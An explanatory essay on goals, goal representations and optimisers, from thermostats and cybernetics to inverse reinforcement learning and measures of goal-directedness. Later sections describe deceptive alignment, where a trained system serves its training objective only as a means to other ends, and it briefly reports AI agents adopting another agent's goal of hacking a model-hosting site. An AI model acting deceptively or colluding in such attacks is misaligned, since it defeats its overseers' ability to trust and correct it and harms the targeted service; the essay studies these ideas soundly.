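# Terms for a goal, its representation and the optimiser in goal-directed systems

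## What the terms separate

A goal is an outcome that a person, an animal or a machine acts to bring about. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word for different things. Sometimes it means the outcome itself, such as a room at 20 degrees, and sometimes it means whatever inside the system specifies that outcome, such as the position of a dial. People also often say that a system "has a goal" when they mean the machinery that does the steering. A thermostat simulation from NetLogo, a programming environment for building models, mixes the first two senses. GOAL-TEMP is the name of an adjustable number in the program, but the instructions describe the thermostat's goal as keeping the simulated room at that temperature.

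Separate terms make it easier to avoid confusing a goal with its representation or with the optimiser. The *target* is the outcome, or set of outcomes, that a system tends to bring about or aims at. A *goal representation* is whatever inside the system specifies its target. The *optimiser* is the mechanism that selects actions, plans or designs because they serve the represented goal. The *goal-making process* is the training, evolution or design that gave the system its goal representation and its optimiser. In *telopheme telophore and telotect*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2023) coined three other terms for a related division of a mind with different boundaries.

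### A thermostat that overheats the room

Suppose a thermostat's dial is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 2 degrees low. A switch compares the reading with the dial and runs the heater whenever the reading is lower. When the room reaches 20 degrees, the sensor reads 18, so the heater keeps running. The room settles at 22 degrees, when the sensor reads 20.

In his Stanford lecture notes, *Feedback control systems*, Boyd derives the general rule for a loop whose response is proportional to the error. If the sensor adds an error *d* to the true value, the controlled quantity shifts by −*d* × *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the loop gain, a measure of how strongly the whole loop responds to a discrepancy. If the sensor reads 2 degrees too low (*d* = −2), a gain of 1 leaves the room 1 degree too warm, a gain of 10 leaves it 1.8 degrees too warm, and a gain of 100 leaves it almost 2 degrees too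 warm. A more powerful controller therefore makes this fault worse. A heater running at a fixed, precomputed power would avoid it because it uses no sensor, but couldn't adjust to changes in the weather. In Boyd's example of an electrically heated plate, surroundings 5°F colder than expected leave the plate 5°F too cool without feedback and less than half a degree too cool with it.

The target is the hardest part of the overheating thermostat to name. If the target is what the system reliably brings about, it is a room at 22 degrees, since the room returns to 22 after someone opens and shuts a window. If it is what the markings on the dial mean to the household, it is a room at 20. The target could even be described as a sensor reading of 20, which the thermostat achieves exactly. These answers coincide when the sensor is accurate, so one word is usually enough for all three.

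The goal representation is the position of the dial. The optimiser, in a loose sense, is the switch that selects on or off. The heater only carries out that selection, and engineers call it an actuator to distinguish it from the controller. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves "optimiser" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans, which excludes the switch because it follows one fixed rule. The manufacturer built the switch and printed the scale, and somebody in the house turned the dial to its setting.

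Each part needs a different repair. The table gives the room's final temperature when the household wants 20 degrees.

| Repair | Dial at 20, sensor reads 2 low | Dial at 22 by mistake, sensor accurate | Dial at 20, sensor accurate, heater too weak for the weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 22 | 17 |
| Turn the dial | 20, with the dial at 18 | 20, with the dial at 20 | 17, however high the dial |
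| Recalibrate the sensor | 20 | 22, no error to correct | 17, no error to correct |
| Fit a stronger heater | 22 | 22 | 20 |

Turning down the dial fixes an overheated room whichever fault caused it. But if the sensor reads low, the fix works only because the new dial setting, 18, is too low, which offsets the sensor's error. If a technician later recalibrates the sensor, the room will drop to 18 degrees, and the household may well think the technician caused the problem.

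*Diagnosing Feedback Control Problems*, a page from a control textbook, advises finding the faulty part of a system by comparing input with output at each of four elements: the sensor, the controller, the device that acts on the process, and the process itself. An element whose output does not match its input is at fault. This routine does not check whether the set-point is right. If someone has left the set-point dial at 22 by mistake, all four elements still pass, because each is working correctly.

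In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the AI researcher John McCarthy (1979) described a similar diagnosis in his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. A valve had stuck, so the controller's signal to shut off the hot water had no effect. Neither the upstairs thermostat nor the furnace thermostat was wrong about the temperature it measured. McCarthy was willing to ascribe to a thermostat a few beliefs and a goal ("The room should be ok"), partly to provoke readers who thought such talk sloppy. He noted that anyone who wants to allow for thermometer errors should ascribe to the thermostat a belief about the temperature. On that description, a thermostat that overheats a room because its thermometer is wrong has a false belief, but nothing is wrong with its goal.

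### Content and vehicle

Philosophers of mind distinguish the *content* of a representation, which is what it is about, from its *vehicle*, the thing that carries the content. Frances Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. In a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the vehicle is the dial, a piece of plastic turned to a certain angle and connected to a switch, and the content is a room temperature of 20 degrees.

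The same content can have many vehicles, such as a dial's angle in one thermostat and a stored binary number in another. McCarthy observed that across all possible thermostats, the beliefs one would ascribe vary less than the mechanisms that measure and represent the temperature. The same vehicle can also have different contents, since the same angle on another manufacturer's dial may stand for 18 degrees.

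The encyclopedia article *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which serves to get something done. A sensor reading is indicative, so a reading of 20 in a room at 22 is false. A dial setting is imperative, so a setting of 35 is wrong because nobody should carry out that command, not because it is false.

Martínez also holds that a theory of representation must allow for contents that do not exist, as with hallucinations and beliefs about tree spirits. This matters more for goal representations than for most others, because they are usually in use before the goal has been reached. A thermostat dial set to 20 degrees in a 12-degree room represents a temperature the room has not reached, and it still does so if the heater is broken and the room will never reach it. He adds that contents may be distal, out in the world,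 as well as proximal, close to the representation itself. The thermostat's target could therefore be a 20-degree room, which is distal, or a sensor reading of 20, which is proximal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give a sharper example of a missing target. They imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that contains none. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese looks just like one wandering at random. They are criticising a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which scores behaviour by how well one can predict it by assuming that the agent is optimising for a given outcome. The mouse scores zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that every possible behaviour in that grid does too, so the score cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that does not. They conclude that a measure must distinguish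 being directed at a goal from being able to reach it. The case is evidence against inferring goals from behaviour alone. Somebody who could find the vehicle inside the mouse would have other evidence, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside can settle such questions objectively either.

### Terms from decision theory and machine learning

A more elaborate heating controller, one that plans the day's heating on a computer, can illustrate the remaining terms. Its *world model* is its internal account of how things are and what its actions would lead to. For example, the model might represent the room as being at 17 degrees and predict that an hour at full power would add 3 degrees. A world model can leave some things out without harm. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that a driver planning a route can omit every bicycle path and still choose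 the same road.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for preferred ones, so that a system can compare uncertain prospects by their average utility. The numbers matter only for these comparisons. If a room at 20 degrees scores 10, one at 18 scores 8 and one at 10 scores 0, then a certain 18 degrees beats an even gamble between 20 and 10 by 8 to 5. Doubling every score and adding 3 gives 23, 19 and 3, and the certain 18 degrees still wins, by 19 to 13. Abel and Ho treat such numbers as the syntax, or form, of a goal and the preferences they express as its semantics, or meaning. Their distinction resembles that between vehicle and content, but it concerns notations more than physical states.

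A *policy* is a function that assigns an action to each state the system may be in. For example, a policy might assign full power whenever the room is below 19 degrees before seven in the morning. A policy need not contain a goal representation, and can simply be a long table of states and actions.

*Reward* is a number that a designer's formula assigns to each step of a system's experience. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from such numbers, the usual aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 come to 2 − 0.9 + 0 + 2.916, or about 4.02. A *loss* measures how badly a model's outputs do, so lower is better. *Training* is the process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour, to raise the reward or lower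 the loss. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as a search through possible parameters.

A reward can fail to express the target that its designer had in mind. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who hopes to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, sets a daily goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless slower days are penalised, the runner scores best by repeatedly slowing down and improving again. Some targets cannot be expressed by any reward of the standard kind, which depends only on the most recent state. Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that policies can be divided into acceptable and unacceptable ones so that no such reward ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one. So a target may have many representations in a given notation, or none.

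*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes where every door happens to be red, with a reward for reaching a door. In these mazes, heading for doors and heading for red things earn the same reward. The two behaviours lead to different places only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. There, the base objective, which is the criterion that training used, may differ from the mesa-objective, which is the criterion by which the trained system itself searches, if it searches at all.

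Training also changes which repairs are available. Suppose the reward for a learned heating controller came from a thermometer that read 2 degrees low, while the controller's own sensor was accurate. Training would favour a policy that holds the room at 22 degrees instead of the intended 20. Recalibrating the reward thermometer afterwards would not change the policy's behaviour because, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, a trained system's outputs no longer depend on the objective that selected it. Unless somebody built in an adjustable temperature setting, the owner must train the controller again or find and alter whatever in the policy makes it settle on 22.

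### Statements that slip from one part to another

Much confusion about goals comes from taking a statement that is true of one thing and applying it to another. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would. The designer did the optimising, so it would be a mistake to call the cap an optimiser, however reliably it holds the water in. It is the same mistake to argue that a system must aim at some outcome because its developers trained it for that outcome. The conclusion may be true, but it needs evidence about the trained system.

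Competence and target are just as easy to confuse. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. How well the drone flies is evidence about its optimiser and actuators, but doesn't show what it is carrying. The paper adds that a friendly goal is not enough for safety, which also depends on the system's beliefs. The overheating thermostat is a mild example of this.

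Where a goal came from is a separate question from where its representation is now. The householder chose 20 degrees, but the dial keeps controlling the heater after the householder has left. Some people object that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator, but this uses an answer to the first question to settle the second. The origin also need not be human. *Math for AI safety* cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent had supplied, which was to hack the site of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

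McCarthy returned to thermostats in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), where he imagined a home climate controller that stores each family member's preferences and detects who is in the room. A user who finds the room uncomfortable can suspect any of four causes. The valve may have stuck, or the controller may rank Grandpa above the user, have mistaken the user for Grandpa, or have lost the record of what the user likes. The stuck valve is a fault in the means of acting, and the mistaken identity is a fault in the world model. The ranking belongs to the goal representation, and is not a fault if the family wanted it. The lost record is harder to classify because it described a fact about a person, as a world model does, but also gave the controller its target temperature.

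## The target: what a system aims at

Someone could test the overheating thermostat without opening it, by letting in cold air or warming the room with a second heater. They would find that the room went back to 22 degrees each time, but not that the household wanted 20. Engineers and philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether such tests can establish what a system aims at, or whether somebody has to look inside.

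### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to define purpose by an object's observable behaviour. They considered only the object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to the outside events that modify the object. They deliberately left out its internal structure. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

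Rosenblueth and colleagues call an object's behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo reaches such a condition when it hits the ship. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that the running of a clock is purposeful, although the clockmaker has a purpose, because the hands do not move towards any final position.

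They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague, and most of the precision in their account comes from the mechanism of negative feedback. The gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what it does next, so signals from the goal hold back movements that would overshoot it. They thought all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. When a snake strikes at a frog, the signals come before the strike, which is too fast for the snake to correct by sight. A homing torpedo keeps receiving them until it hits. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour that feedback corrects along the way.

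This removed an old worry that explaining behaviour by its goal requires a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo turns because of signals that reach it now. It also gave experimenters a test, since they could move the ship and see whether the torpedo followed.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definitions were far too broad. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a perfectly still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. They had also left "correlation" undefined, and its ordinary sense covers any mutual relationship between two things. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, attributes another problem case to Taylor's paper. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind will swing back to its lowest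 point, but few people would say that it is trying to get there.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper. By Tugby's account, they accepted some of the cases that critics found absurd, and counted a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful to a small degree. They also argued that a designer's intention does not settle a machine's goal, since a weapon might persistently hunt people its designer never meant it to harm.

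In another reply that year, Taylor tied purpose to beliefs and desires, and observed that an agent can know its purpose without watching its own behaviour. He also pointed out that people often pursue things that do not exist, which later critics found the most damaging difficulty.

### Searching for something that is not there

If purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal, a search for a missing object cannot be purposeful, because the object sends no signals. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives the example of a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. The salmon behaves much as it would if the stream were full, and it seems strange to say that it has lost its goal because of a drought it knows nothing about.

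The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed the problem in 1959 and 1963. In one of his examples, a dog shut in a cave paws at a door that never opens, so the exit exists but the dog never reaches it. If a system doesn't have to reach its goal, something else has to determine which goal it failed to reach. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) retells his example of a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouching fits a cat waiting for a mouse and a cat waiting for a bird equally well.

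Knowing that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared does not establish that it was after a mouse in particular. If a hungry cat would have pounced on a bird too, we can conclude only that it was after small prey. Tugby describes a different problem with the dog. Suppose it is freezing outside, and the dog, feeling the cold on its nose when the door opens, decides to stay in. It wanted to get out until that moment, yet it would not have left. Adding "provided the dog's goal did not change" gives the right answer, but uses "goal" in a definition meant to explain goals. Specifying "ideal conditions" is also circular, though less obviously, because one must already know the dog's goal to say which conditions are ideal for it.

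This circularity means that goals cannot be defined entirely in terms of behaviour, but it is a much smaller problem for an experimenter who treats behaviour as evidence of a goal. For example, opening the cave door on several days, some of them warm, would be a sensible way to find out what the dog wants.

### A programme inside or a pattern outside

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr located the goal inside the organism. He held that a process is goal-directed if an internal programme controls it. Garson, in *Function and Teleology*, quotes his definition of a programme as "coded or prearranged information" that leads a process toward a given end. The salmon's programme exists before the journey begins, whether or not there is water in the stream. Mayr accepted that feedback often helps an organism reach its goal, but regarded it as an aid to precision.

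Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, had two main objections to Mayr's definition. First, a knee reflex is as programmed as anything in the body, yet nobody thinks a knee has a goal. Second, people reliably judge which processes are goal-directed without seeing a programme, so their judgement must rest on something else. Okasha finds the second objection weak, because how people recognise a thing and what makes it that thing are different questions. He doubts Mayr's definition because the genome reacts to its surroundings, and which genes are active depends on environmental triggers, so calling it a fixed set of instructions is at best a metaphor. Garson adds that the phrase "toward a given end" brings the notion of a goal back into the definition.

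Nagel explained goal-directedness by how a system's parts compensate for one another. His example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove more water when a person drinks a lot and less when the person sweats. The state is *plastic*, because the body can reach it from many starting points and by different routes, and *persistent*, because the body adjusts when something disturbs it. Nagel described a system by a list of variables, one for the state of each relevant part. The system is goal-directed if, when a change in one variable would on its own push it out of its goal state, other variables change so as to keep it there or bring it back. A system that can compensate for a wider range of changes is more goal-directed.

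A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from many starting points. To exclude it, Nagel required that the variables be independent, meaning that no law of nature ties their values together at a given moment. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with spinning arms that control the flow of steam. An engineer who disconnects the governor can have any engine speed together with any arm speed, so the two are independent, and the connection between them regulates the engine. Thermostats pass this test too. The ball fails it because nobody can disconnect its position from the force that pulls it back, since the laws of motion fix both. But Tugby asks why, if goal-directedness comes in degrees, we should not say that the ball has a little of it.

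Daniel McShea, a biologist who also writes philosophy, accepts persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness but argues that their cause lies outside the system, in a larger field that surrounds it and guides it from wherever it is. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, for example, moves within a concentration gradient. If a current carries it off course, it is still in the gradient, which steers it back. The account also fits a torpedo that follows the noise of a ship. However, a decoy making the same noise would attract the torpedo just as well, and one would then have to decide whether its target was the ship or any source of that noise. The dog in the cave is harder to explain this way, because no obvious field outside the dog makes leaving the cave its goal.

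Behavioural experiments can settle some of these questions. Freshwater plankton rise and sink over the course of a day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, since they respond to artificial lamps. Wright thought the benefit to them was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks escape from predators is more likely. Light and safety go together in nature, so watching the plankton in a lake would not show which of the two they follow. An experimenter can find out by using a lamp to change the light without changing the danger from predators.

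### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) returns to the behavioural approach but applies it to a whole system together with its surroundings. His definition starts from a *configuration space*, the set of all possible arrangements of the system's parts. An *optimising system* tends to move into a small *target set* of configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way.

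For the overheating thermostat, the system is the room, the sensor, the switch and the heater, with the dial left at 20. The target set contains every configuration with the room at 22 degrees. The basin contains the configurations in which the room is colder and the heater can warm it to 22, or warmer and will cool to 22 once the heater stops. An open window is a disturbance, and the system recovers once the window is shut. Turning the dial, however, makes the room settle at a different temperature. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a small change like this gives it a new target set and leaves it an optimising system.

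Each part of the definition excludes some systems. A satellite knocked into a new orbit stays there instead of returning to its old one, and a bottle cap that has come off does not return to the bottle. Gas released into one corner of a box spreads out from almost any starting arrangement, but it can end up in nearly all the possible arrangements, so the target set is not small. A ball in a valley qualifies, and Flint accepts it without requiring Nagel's extra condition.

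The main advantage of this definition is that one can identify a target without first finding an optimiser. A growing tree turns soil, air and light into more tree from many starting conditions, and recovers from the loss of a branch, yet it has no obvious separable part that is the optimiser. The definition also applies when the mechanism is not what observers expected. *Portia* spiders reach their prey by long detours during which they lose sight of it. Experiments that Okasha describes showed that the spiders choose each direction by a simple rule based on horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to plan the route. The spider and its surroundings are an optimising system whether the spider plans or follows the rule.

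The drawback is that Flint's target belongs to an agent and its surroundings together. A mouse and a grid with cheese in it may form an optimising system whose target set is the configurations where the mouse has the cheese. Without the cheese there is no such set, however hard the mouse looks. Someone who wants to predict what the same mouse will do in another grid has to separate the mouse from its surroundings again.

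### The behavioural objective

Machine-learning researchers usually describe a target by a reward function instead of a set of configurations. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *behavioural objective* for the objective that a system appears to be optimising, judging from its behaviour alone. They suggest thinking of it as the objective that perfect *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. This method looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. The behavioural objective may differ from both the base objective and any mesa-objective.

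The term "*the* behavioural objective" is misleading, however, because behaviour always fits more than one objective. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Suppose a mouse always takes the shortest route to the cheese. A reward of 1 for reaching the cheese promptly makes that behaviour optimal, and so does a reward of 100. Adding 3 points for every step towards the cheese and subtracting 3 for every step away doesn't change the best route either, because every route that starts four steps away and ends at the cheese gains the same 12 points.

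A constant reward is the extreme case. If every step earns 5 points whatever the mouse does, and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted total over an endless future is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The total is the same whether the mouse heads for the cheese, runs away or falls asleep, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one.

Ng and Russell gave a general condition. Relabel the actions so that the observed policy takes the same action *a* everywhere, and let *R* be the list of rewards for the states. Let *P* be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under *a*, let *Q* be the corresponding table for some alternative action, and let γ be the discount factor. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

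(*P* − *Q*)(*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

in every state, where *I* is the identity matrix. The expression (*I* − γ*P*)⁻¹*R* lists the long-run value of each state under the observed policy, so the inequality requires the observed action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as the alternative would. A constant reward makes all the values equal and satisfies the condition with zero on the left.

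More varied observations rule out some candidates. If we move the cheese and the mouse follows it, we can rule out a reward for reaching the left-hand corner. Similarly, a maze with blue doors can distinguish a liking for doors from a liking for red things. No experiment can rule out the constant reward, because it is consistent with anything the mouse might do, but for the same reason it predicts nothing.

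### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, devised the measure that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise with their grid without cheese. It rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that it is justified to ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares a prediction based on a utility function with blind guessing:

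MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the policy the system follows, *d* is a decision, *s* is the information available to the system when it decides, and *n* is the number of actions open to it. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when it follows π. The set of possible predictions π′ consists of the most random policy for each achievable average utility. Each of these policies represents a system that pursues the goal with some degree of competence and has no other regularities. The measure uses the one that best predicts the system's real behaviour.

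Imagine a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely, that can see where the cheese is. Reaching it is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes the right way 90% of the time. The best prediction in the set is a policy that also goes the right way 90% of the time, and using natural logarithms its average score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.095 − 0.230 = −0.325.

A coin toss scores ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.368, so the behaviour is about 0.37 *nats* more predictable than a coin toss. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Predicting that the mouse goes right 99% of the time would be overconfident and gain only 0.22 nats, and predicting 60% would gain 0.14. For a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.19, as MacDermott and colleagues report.

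In the table, β is the rationality parameter of the best-predicting policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's utility.

| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | β | MEG in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |

A mouse that moves away from the cheese 90% of the time scores as high as one that moves towards it just as often, because both patterns are equally unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that such behaviour could be given a negative sign. A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, scores zero because, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable, knowing where the cheese is does not help to predict it.

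One can also read the score as an amount of evidence. Over ten separate decisions, the 90% mouse would typically produce a record about 40 times more probable on the cheese hypothesis than on coin tossing. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because the set of predictions stays the same. A constant utility remains on the list of objectives that fit, but it always scores zero, because every policy then has the same average utility and the most random policy is blind guessing.

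If the goal is unknown, the investigator can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a goal region without being blown over a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square to four, each time studying a policy that was optimal for the reward. The score for the true reward fell, since doing well on an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The best score among the utility functions they searched stayed higher, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares. A goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did, so an observer would have inferred a smaller target than the designer's.

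A system's means can also look like its goals. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, it appears at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. For example, a controller that can make a household comfortable only by changing the temperature will appear at least as goal-directed towards temperature as towards comfort.

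A goal-directedness score depends heavily on which variables the investigator chooses. If the class of utility functions is wide enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. If the investigator overlooks the variable the system actually aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. The score also describes behaviour only under the test conditions, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early choice sends them to different parts of an environment.

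Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness without choosing a utility function. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward at random and then a near-optimal policy for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. In small environments with ten states and four actions, they trained a classifier to distinguish optimised policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it where it was, which optimised policies did less often. This may show that a policy has some goal without identifying the goal.

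### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from cases like these that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, not any goal the system has independently of the model. They think this follows from Dennett's view, according to which several goals can be equally good interpretations of the same behaviour.

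Besides the grid without cheese, they imagine one where a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement reaches the black hole as well as any other strategy. They also put two mice in one grid, each deciding what to do based on what the other will do. The causal diagram then contains a loop, and the methods for resolving such loops become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. To test whether looking inside a system helps, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks and gave the networks' raw weights to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network had learned.

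Defenders of such measures can answer most of these objections. Rajcic and Søgaard call the behavioural definition too permissive because it would make any agent goal-directed towards things it cannot influence. The formula gives zero in such cases, and MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence, not necessarily a lack of goal-directedness. A grid without cheese is a bad test of whether a mouse likes cheese. An investigator can add some, and MacDermott and colleagues' method already assumes that the investigator can run the policy in the environment and measure what happens. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves mention a proposal by Everitt and colleagues (2025) for separating willingness from ability, in which investigators first measure what a system can do and then compare its behaviour with the best those abilities allow.

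The example of the two mice shows that some calculations are too large to carry out, not that there is nothing to calculate. An investigator can hold one mouse's policy fixed and treat it as part of the other's environment, though this leaves out how each would adapt to the other. The network experiment shows that one kind of classifier could not identify a task from raw weights. Networks with very different weights can compute the same function, and testing them on well-chosen inputs might have easily told the two groups apart. If so, the result favours behavioural tests over using that kind of classifier on raw weights.

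Dependence on a model is also less serious than it sounds, because two people who agree on the variables, the utility function and the environment will calculate the same MEG. Similarly, a train's speed depends on whether it is measured from the platform or from another train, but observers who use the same reference point will agree on it. People may still disagree about which variables to use, and the formula cannot settle that. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can have practical value if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

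Their objection about detail is the hardest to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow or an end to its hunger, and it may want it now or by this evening. An experimenter can separate any two of these by swapping the cheese for a yellow block or feeding the mouse beforehand, as the lamp separated light from safety for the plankton. But every test leaves other descriptions that fit equally well. Scientists face the same problem when they draw a curve through a finite number of points, and they usually prefer a simple curve and check it against new data. For a goal, the most important new data come from the situations in which the system will be used, and nobody may be able to test those in advance.

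## The representation: a copy of the objective or a pointer to it

Two heating controllers can hold a room at 20 degrees for years and still represent their goals differently. One stores the number 20, while the other stores an instruction to provide whatever temperature the household prefers, and its world model contains a record that the household prefers 20. Nobody could distinguish them by the room's temperature until that preference changed. If the household came to prefer 22, the second controller could learn this and warm the room, while the first would keep it at 20 until somebody changed the stored number.

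The controller that looks up the household's preference has a *pointer*, a goal representation that refers to a description of the target held elsewhere, usually in the world model. The word comes from programming, where a pointer is the stored address of some data. In these terms, the record of a user's preferences that McCarthy's climate controller lost was part of its world model, and its goal representation pointed to that record.

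A pointer makes the goal depend on the accuracy of the world model. If the controller wrongly records that the family likes 26 degrees, it will overheat the room, although nothing is wrong with its instruction to provide what they prefer. The controller with the stored number cannot make this mistake, but it also cannot benefit from better information about their preferences.

### Internalising an objective and modelling it

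Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar distinction for trained systems that search among options. After long training on varied tasks, such a system probably has to contain a full description of the base objective somewhere. In *internalisation*, training adjusts the system's own objective until it matches the base objective. In *modelling*, the description becomes part of the system's world model.

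Information usually reaches the system's objective and its knowledge of the world by different routes. Training changes the objective by changing the system's parameters, whereas the system can learn facts about the world from its inputs as it runs. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might read about current AI methods and work out how its developers trained it. But training can also build information about the base objective into the system's expectations about which tasks it will receive, without adding it to the system's own objective.

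A system can model the base objective without pursuing it for its own sake, just as an employee can know what the boss wants and not care. It might serve the base objective only as a means to some other end, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. Alternatively, its own objective might point to its model of the base objective, which they call *corrigible alignment*. "Corrigible" normally describes a system that tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it. When a corrigibly aligned system finds that it has misunderstood the base objective, it corrects its model, and this changes what it pursues.

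Such a system is corrigible with respect to the base objective, but not necessarily with respect to what the programmers intended. Suppose again that a heating controller's reward comes from a thermometer that reads 2 degrees low. A controller whose objective pointed to the base objective would investigate the thermometer, learn about the error, and hold the room at 22 degrees more reliably.

At least one popular introduction to these ideas calls the pointer case "proxy alignment", which can confuse readers because Hubinger and colleagues use that term for a system that has learned to pursue a stand-in for the base objective. For example, the system might seek red things when the base objective is to find doors. A proxy-aligned system looks aligned in training but may go wrong elsewhere, whereas a corrigibly aligned system, as they define it, keeps pursuing the base objective when conditions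 change.

### Why a pointer might be cheaper

Suppose a complicated objective takes 10,000 bits to write out, and the world model already contains it as one of a million concepts. A pointer to that concept takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, while a second copy of the objective would take another 10,000. A training process that favours short descriptions would therefore favour the pointer.

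Hubinger and colleagues add that a system with a pointer need not store the whole description even once, because it can look up parts of the description in its surroundings each time it runs. An internally aligned system has to carry the full objective from the start, because it would have no reason to revise it in light of new information and so would not fill in anything missing.

A pointer saves space only if the objective is complicated. A heating controller with 64 dial settings can store its set-point in 6 bits, so using a 20-bit address to find it would save nothing. A pointer also takes longer to use, since the system must work out what the objective is before pursuing it. Training that penalises slow computation therefore favours a copy.

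Another difficulty is the order in which the parts develop. A pointer is useful only once the system has some model of the base objective to point to. But a system with such a model might already be serving the base objective for reasons of its own. It would then score well without a pointer, and there would be little training pressure to add one. Deceptive alignment also shortens the system's description as much as a pointer does, so description length is a reason to expect pointers rather than copies, but not rather than deception.

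Which representation forms may depend largely on whether the system learns about the base objective faster than training changes its own objective. Memory that carries over between tasks would speed up the learning, and training in small steps would slow the change in the objective. Hubinger and colleagues call their analysis speculative. It gives a reason to look for pointers in systems with rich world models, but description length alone is not enough to conclude that a particular system has one.

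### Pointing at things that nobody observes

A pointer also needs something to refer to, and it is not always clear what that is. John Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values depend mostly on *latent variables*, quantities in a person's world model that the person infers rather than observes directly. We use the light that reaches our eyes to infer that there are trees. We infer other people's happiness even less directly, from their faces and what they tell us.

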